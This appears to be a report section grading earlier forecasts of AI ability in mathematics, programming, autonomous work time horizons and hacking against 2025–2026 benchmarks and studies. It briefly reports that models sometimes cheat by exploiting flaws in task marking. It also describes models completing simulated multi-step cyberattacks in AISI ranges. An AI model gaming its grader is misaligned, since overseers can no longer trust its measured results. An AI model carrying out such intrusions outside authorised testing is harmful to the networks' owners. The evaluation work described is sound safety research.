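OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills proof to five outside physicists before publishing anything. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem, so they could accept the result as true without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI still had not released.

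Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October complained that papers were almost impossible to understand and that new results were kept secret. Hindustan Times reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job. A mathematician quoted in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* said one manuscript was so unclear that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it immediately.

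### When a forecaster has to decide

Whether a forecast counts as met can depend on how much weight the grader gives to clear writing. Ajeya Cotra faced this question in August 2026, when she rescored her January predictions for the end of the year. She had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. She counted the Olympiad prediction as decisively met.

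At first she also thought the paper prediction had clearly come true, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs. Several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence she called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. She acknowledged that models still wrote so poorly that the literal prediction might not come true by the end of the year.

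The objection was a good one because she had written "write a paper", and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that people helped prepare the manuscripts even for the company's ten summer results. A grader who keeps to her wording should leave the claim open, and can record separately that AI has produced mathematics good enough for such a paper.

Even if the claim counts as met, 20% wasn't necessarily too low. Cotra made five predictions at about that probability, on subjects from video games to planning a wedding, and one of the five should come true if her probabilities were right. In August, she thought only the mathematics prediction had come true. However, she judged that progress across all her categories was 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead.

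### Proving theorems, choosing problems and building theories

Steinhardt's claim about outcompeting mathematicians covers several skills. More narrowly, he expected GPT-2030 to be better than most professionals "at proving well-posed theorems". OpenAI's unreleased model has probably reached that level already. Most mathematicians never settle a famous open problem, and this model appears to have settled several, with formal proofs. The combinatorics test would show whether it is as reliable on ordinary theorems chosen without regard to whether the model can solve them.

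The forecast's claim about quantity, ten times the yearly output of America's 3,000 mathematicians every few days, is further off. If each mathematician wrote two papers a year, OpenAI's October release would equal about 12% of their yearly output. More computation could quickly increase the number of manuscripts, but people already can't keep up with reading them.

There is much less evidence that models can choose worthwhile problems. OpenAI supplied the roughly 4,000 problems in its evaluation, and mathematicians had drawn attention to most of the well-known ones long before. Whether a question is worth years of work depends on what its answer would lead to, which no automatic checker can assess.

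The main results also relied on theories people had already developed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had the idea of using an outside force to make fluid equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used their approach, with help from language models, to prove breakdown for a fluid without viscosity. They posted the proof the day before OpenAI's announcement and have accused OpenAI of taking their unpublished ideas, according to The Week's *Proof*. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten summer results also used recent ideas without properly citing them.

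The Yang–Mills proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. On that view, the model supplied a great deal of skilled labour for an existing plan, as Steinhardt's argument about copies would predict.

The mass gap, the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, would be a better test of whether a model can build a theory. Witten sees nothing comparable to Balaban's work for a model to start from, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it before 2030 with methods that mathematicians then adopted for other problems, the broader version of Steinhardt's claim would be much easier to accept. Models are far ahead of forecasts at proving theorems, but people still choose the problems and develop most of the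 ideas behind the proofs.

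## Grading the programming forecasts

Steinhardt also expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at programming, and cited a Metaculus forecast that a model would solve 80% of the APPS problems by 2027. He didn't say which programmers he was comparing it to, so "superhuman" could mean winning timed contests, fixing bugs in real projects better than their developers, or delivering more working software to users than professional teams. Models have done much better at contests than at the other two.

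### The APPS forecast that nobody settled

APPS is a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, and the forecast covers its hardest, competition-level problems. In 2023 Steinhardt reported scores of 7.8% for DeepMind's AlphaCode and 25.5% for Parsel, a newer system. He thought a score of 80% would beat all but the very best people.

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) requires a model to reach that score with its first attempt at each problem. The question was still open in July 2025, with a median date of 5 April 2027. Steinhardt had also quoted 2027 two years earlier, although models had improved a great deal in between. Forecasters put a quarter of their probability on a model reaching the score almost immediately. Some may have thought it was about to happen, while others may have forgotten to update old predictions.

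A companion question covers the easiest APPS problems. Metaculus graded two of its yearly parts, one at 7.08% (the median forecast was 11.9%) and one at 54.5% (the median was 42.5%). The question's final result was due on 31 December 2025, but Metaculus still hadn't settled it in June 2026. APPS seems to have fallen out of use, so the 80% forecast may never get a formal result.

A grader could run a current model on the old problems, but these have been public since at least 2021 and are probably in the model's training data. Otherwise, the grader should choose a substitute test that matches the meaning of the original claim, preferably before looking at the results. The grader should record the substitute's result separately and leave the original claim unresolved. Since Steinhardt took 80% to mean better than nearly everyone, a contest against the best human programmers is a reasonable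 substitute.

### Programming contests

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students share one computer for five hours, and their programs must pass hidden tests. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Two years earlier, AlphaCode had performed only about as well as the median contestant on Codeforces.

Language models therefore reached a superhuman level in contest programming more than four years before 2030. If the contest result stands in for APPS, the APPS forecast also came true more than a year before its median date. The two measures differ, because contestants can submit a corrected program after a failure, while the APPS question counts only the first attempt. The lead was also only one problem in one final, and the ranking doesn't account for the cost of computation.

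### Repairing existing software

SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real project and a description of a bug. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Progress on the benchmark was slower than forecasters expected, and the AI Futures Project said it was surprised that scores fell short of its own prediction.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a more formal forecast in February 2025. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, σ, from Elo ratings to benchmark scores:

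Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

The constants *c* to *f* were fitted to earlier results. For January 2026, the method predicted 87% for models with the best supporting software and 54% with simple software. The large gap is realistic, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software.

| Forecast | Date | Predicted | Best score |
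|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey, median | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (end of 2025) |

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low because it left out recent gains from inference-time compute, but it was about six points too high. That error is smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points when they tested it on older benchmarks.

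The benchmark may explain part of the miss. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model could legitimately score no more than about 84%, which is below all three forecasts. The real limit is probably higher, because the models Epoch AI ran solved 87% of the problems between them. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum score of 100% for their curve.

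OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. With errors in both directions, a further rise of a few points on SWE-bench Verified would be little evidence of greater skill.

Even with perfect tests, the benchmark couldn't show that a model repairs code better than people do, because each problem comes from a fault that a project's developers had already fixed. Software repair lags the forecasts made in 2025, and the superhuman claim remains unproven. A fair test would need recent problems, reliable tests and skilled programmers working under the same time limit as the model.

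### How much more software developers produce

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. In April 2026 the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 from early 2025.

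Part of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same over those months. In their main estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Starting to use AI accounted for only about 12%, and the rest built up as developers used it more. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools.

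The developers don't seem to have met the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company was an unusually good place for AI to succeed. It set no limit on AI spending, and the cost of Claude Code rose about 20-fold in nine months to $856 per developer per month. He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry.

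The gain was also concentrated in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. This may help explain why Becker, Rush and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers working on mature projects took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI.

It takes more work to turn a pull request into software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

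| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The figures leave out software that companies write for internal use, where AI might have helped more.

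### Why more code adds so little output

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck in the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it, *x*, with human effort, *h*. A standard formula for this is:

output = (a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × h^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here *a* is the weight given to the earlier stage's output, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Raising output further would require adding human effort or finding a way to do without it.

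Contests avoid this problem because they leave out most of the human work. The problem statement specifies exactly what the program has to do, an automatic judge marks the program, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. SWE-bench adds a large body of existing code, but the task still ends when the tests pass. At a company, people have to decide what to build, check that a change is safe and keep the software working for years.

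Review was already under strain at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% after it, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of code changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but wouldn't reveal code that was slowly becoming harder to maintain.

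Other studies also find less human review where AI does more of the work, though the size of the effect varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. The review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

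Teams may be turning to automated review because they can't keep up with reviewing code themselves. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) support that explanation. In the same paper, 79% of respondents used AI to understand a pull request or guide their own review. If automated reviewers become reliable enough to replace people, much of the review bottleneck could disappear.

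The evidence on maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues cite research showing that developers rewrite agents' code more often, but also a controlled experiment in which programmers had no more trouble extending code written with AI.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

One large project had most of its specification and checking in place before the AI started. Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million monthly downloads. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the rewrite would have taken a small team a full year. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

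He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. He then ran 64 copies at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

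The first draft took about two days and didn't compile, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Claude fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, then worked through Bun's existing tests. For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored about 50 automated workflows. When he found a problem, he changed the instructions that had produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

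Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result, but outsiders have confirmed parts of his account. The programmer Simon Willison found evidence that his installation of Claude Code was already running on the Rust version (Willison, 2026). Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, reported that the new version handled failures that the old one could not. The stable release came out on 20 August, according to Bun (2026). A follow-up release about two weeks later fixed 202 issues, some of which may have been unrelated to the port.

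The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and a test suite with a million assertions could check whether it did. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked with either version. A team building a new product has neither advantage. The port is good evidence that a model can do a year's worth of well-specified programming in days under one engineer's supervision. It is much weaker evidence that a model can decide what to build, and it is too recent for anyone to know how easy the new code will be to maintain.

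The forecast that models would be superhuman at delivering software has not come true. The 1.46-fold gain in pull requests and the 1.3-fold gain in releases were both measured in people working with AI, whereas a superhuman model would have to outperform a professional team without relying on its members to specify and check the work. Both studies used data from no later than spring 2026, so newer models may already do better. Growth in releases and lasting use would be better evidence of that than another jump in the amount of code.

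## Measuring how long a model can work without help

How much a model can deliver without a professional team depends partly on how long it can work before someone has to correct it. Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that GPT-2030 could do several days of human-equivalent work between corrections, so a person would step in every several hours if it ran at five times human speed. Three eight-hour working days would fit that guess, since a model at that speed would finish 24 hours of human work in just under five hours.

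Models in 2023 could write a few thousand tokens before getting stuck, equivalent to roughly six to ten minutes of human thought. That is fairly close to GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

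1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools, six times each. A program marks the results.
3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
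4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds in five of six attempts at 15-minute tasks, three of six at one-hour tasks and one of six at four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour. The odds of success fall fivefold each time the tasks get four times longer, so β is ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.16. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which puts the 80% horizon at 60 / 4^(1/1.16) minutes, or about 18 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 2% chance of success on a 24-hour task.

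A model's 50% horizon reflects an average over tasks, and its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from particular things it couldn't do, so another attempt would not have helped.

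### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first five rows below come from the estimates METR released in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
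| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours in February to about 12. The January values for other recent models may also be somewhat too high.

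The 80% horizons are much shorter. GPT-4's was 37 seconds and Opus 4.6's was about an hour before the correction. Naam gives 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

Leading models passed 74 minutes, the on-track value for December 2026, in spring 2025, between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. By early 2026, about three years into a period of more than seven, Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 93% of the way from GPT-4's to 24 hours on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about ten weeks to go from 16 hours to 24.

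Models are also ahead of the projection on the stricter 80% horizon. GPT-4's was 37 seconds, and growth at the projected rate would have raised that to about 31 minutes. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both exceed this.

People who followed the trend closely also expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 50% horizon of 24 hours, the level this report takes Steinhardt to have predicted for 2030. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

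### How wrong the numbers could be

METR's January set of 228 tasks includes only 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those, and the other 26 have estimated times. A model like Opus 4.6 also solves most of the shorter tasks, so the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on the few long ones. As a result, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The low end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is still more than four times the on-track value.

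The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The human completion times are another source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, which ignores people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data and found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Dividing Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon by 2.3 gives 7 hours, still far above 74 minutes.

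The on-track value may be too easy a target. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans, and fits a flexible curve instead. On that curve, difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily elsewhere. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

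GPT-4 started in the range where progress was easy. In the extreme case, progress up to 30 minutes took no effort, and all the forecast growth had to come between 30 minutes and 24 hours. The on-track value would then be about 3.5 hours instead of 74 minutes. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview exceed that higher value too.

Some newer results are hard to interpret because models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. METR checks its runs for such attempts. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours, slightly behind Opus 4.6, to over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, depending on how it scored those attempts. Both figures are above the on-track value, but the range is too wide to show how much models improved after Mythos Preview.

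In November Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

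### A long task and a long run

METR says a 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can run, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent could spend a week on a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems without doing any task METR would count as longer than an hour.

Steinhardt counted human-equivalent days, so a measure in human time fits his claim better than clock time. But his claim was about when a model would need correction, and METR's tasks leave out many of the reasons people correct a model. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Nobody changes the goal partway through or adds a requirement they forgot to write down.

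The human times also come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer might be. Someone who already knows the project can work much faster, up to ten times as fast according to Naam. At that ratio, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would be about 96 minutes of an experienced employee's work, only a little above the on-track value.

METR's main series covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and score substantially lower when marking covers the whole piece of work rather than only whether it passes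 automatic tests.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, November update) gives success rates for the tasks OpenAI researchers assign to coding agents, grouped by how long the company estimates they would take a person. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's type of curve to those figures, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

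| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough because two points are barely enough to fit a curve, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest task in the data. The 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is much shorter than METR's figures for leading models but above the on-track value of 74 minutes. It doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got better at hard tasks they had usually failed, but they still failed many easier ones.

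Naam got similar 80% horizons, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He then compared these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

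People who know a project work faster on it, which could account for a factor of about ten and leaves a gap of three to four times unexplained. Naam attributes this gap to the messiness of real work. Some of it could also come from error in the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those horizons directly.

How often a model succeeds without help depends on the type of work as well as its length, so a single time horizon for "research" hides differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

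In OpenAI's earlier data, which ran to the summer, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A model that met Steinhardt's forecast would routinely complete tasks of that length without intervention.

Whether models are on track therefore depends on how reliable they have to be. On real research tasks, they are ahead at 50% success, unless the harder target of 3.5 hours is right. At 80% success, they can handle tasks only about half as long as the 31 minutes needed to be on track. The 31-minute target may be too high for real work, since it starts from GPT-4's score on METR's tidier tasks, and GPT-4 would presumably have scored lower on OpenAI's. But the 80% standard seems closer to what Steinhardt meant, because someone has to check all of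 the work if half of it fails.

### Whether one reliable day leads to unlimited work

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, thought progress was unlikely to stop at Steinhardt's guess of several days. In a comment on the 2023 post, he predicted that once a model could work reliably for a day on many different kinds of task, it would quickly learn to continue for weeks, months, years and then indefinitely. He expected the skills needed for a day's work, such as noticing mistakes and planning around them, to carry over to longer spans.

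Another reader asked where this transfer would come from. The reader thought people would check on a model after three days mainly because it had lost track of what they currently wanted. An employee could also work for weeks without talking to a manager, but the employee's idea of the project would drift away from the manager's. If the reader is right, better skills alone wouldn't remove the need for supervision.

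Faster doubling would support Kokotajlo, and the doubling of time horizons has sped up. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. However, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. On that view, the acceleration comes from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, so Kokotajlo's explanation isn't needed.

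In one AI 2027 curve, the growth rate rises over time and the 80% horizon reaches 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's earlier tasks. *tdko's shortform* called this strong evidence against the curve and expressed doubt that any model would come close to 4 hours that year. By Naam's figure, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours early in 2026, so the curve was off by only months.

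Kokotajlo's prediction also implies that tasks should stop getting harder with length beyond about a day. Fithian found a range where length hardly matters, but it runs from 2 to 30 minutes, and difficulty rises steadily on longer tasks. His data include too few tasks longer than a day to show whether difficulty levels off there. Kokotajlo's prediction applies only once a model can reliably do day-long tasks across many kinds of work. No model has met that condition, so the prediction remains untested.

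METR's main series provides almost no evidence about the reader's objection, because the instructions don't change while a model works. The November tests are more relevant, because a model has to understand what METR's researchers would want to know in order to design a useful evaluation. Every model failed. The frequent interventions at OpenAI are consistent with the objection, but ordinary mistakes could also explain them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found that people remain in control and use models largely as research assistants, although it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

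If Kokotajlo is right, human interventions should become rare soon after models can reliably finish a day's work, whereas if the reader is right, people will still step in every few days to say what they want, even when the model has made no mistakes. A company could check which explanation is right by recording how much work an agent does between interventions and whether each intervention fixed an error or changed the goal.

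## Grading the hacking forecast

Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at hacking as well as programming, but he gave no score, milestone or comparison group for hacking. He originally cited an article about ChatGPT and malware that keeps rewriting its own code, then removed the link after two readers objected. One had written such malware as a university project and didn't think it was advanced, and the other pointed out that the article only sketched a design. His remaining support for the forecast was mostly argument. He expected hacking to improve along with programming, and thought a model could search a huge body of code more patiently than a person can. He also argued that break-ins are easy to check, easy to practise on open-source software and easy to run against many targets at once.

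A model carrying out such attacks has to find flaws, combine them into a complete break-in and repeat the process at scale. It also has to do this better than human experts to be superhuman.

### Finding flaws in real software

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracks the number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations. That number was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May.

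Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks.

The jump in discoveries doesn't prove that models became much more skilled, because companies were probably also searching much harder than before. Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

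Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. On an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Better exploits also help defenders, who spend less time on false alarms when a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

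### Completing an attack with many steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models with short hacking challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

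A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

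As with the model Ferrari, when a task has many steps, a small improvement in reliability at each one greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each to finish 30% of the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, which would require about 98%.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
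|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before. The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

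AISI also measured a time horizon for hacking, using its short challenges and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At the faster growth rate, the horizon would have reached about 40 minutes by the following April. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

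Those six tasks are too few to show whether a new, faster trend has begun, and the longest takes only 12 hours. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, so its results understate what they can do. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

### A hardened network with no planted route

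The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no way in built on purpose. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. The model starts without a password and has to take administrative control of the research systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

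AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth.

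GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. The median time per run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only the objective. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

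### What the ranges leave out

AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its machines but still had no security team to respond. In a real company, defenders would have had about 15 hours to stop a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and just over five hours to stop the fastest. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that detecting such an attack helps only if defenders react in time.

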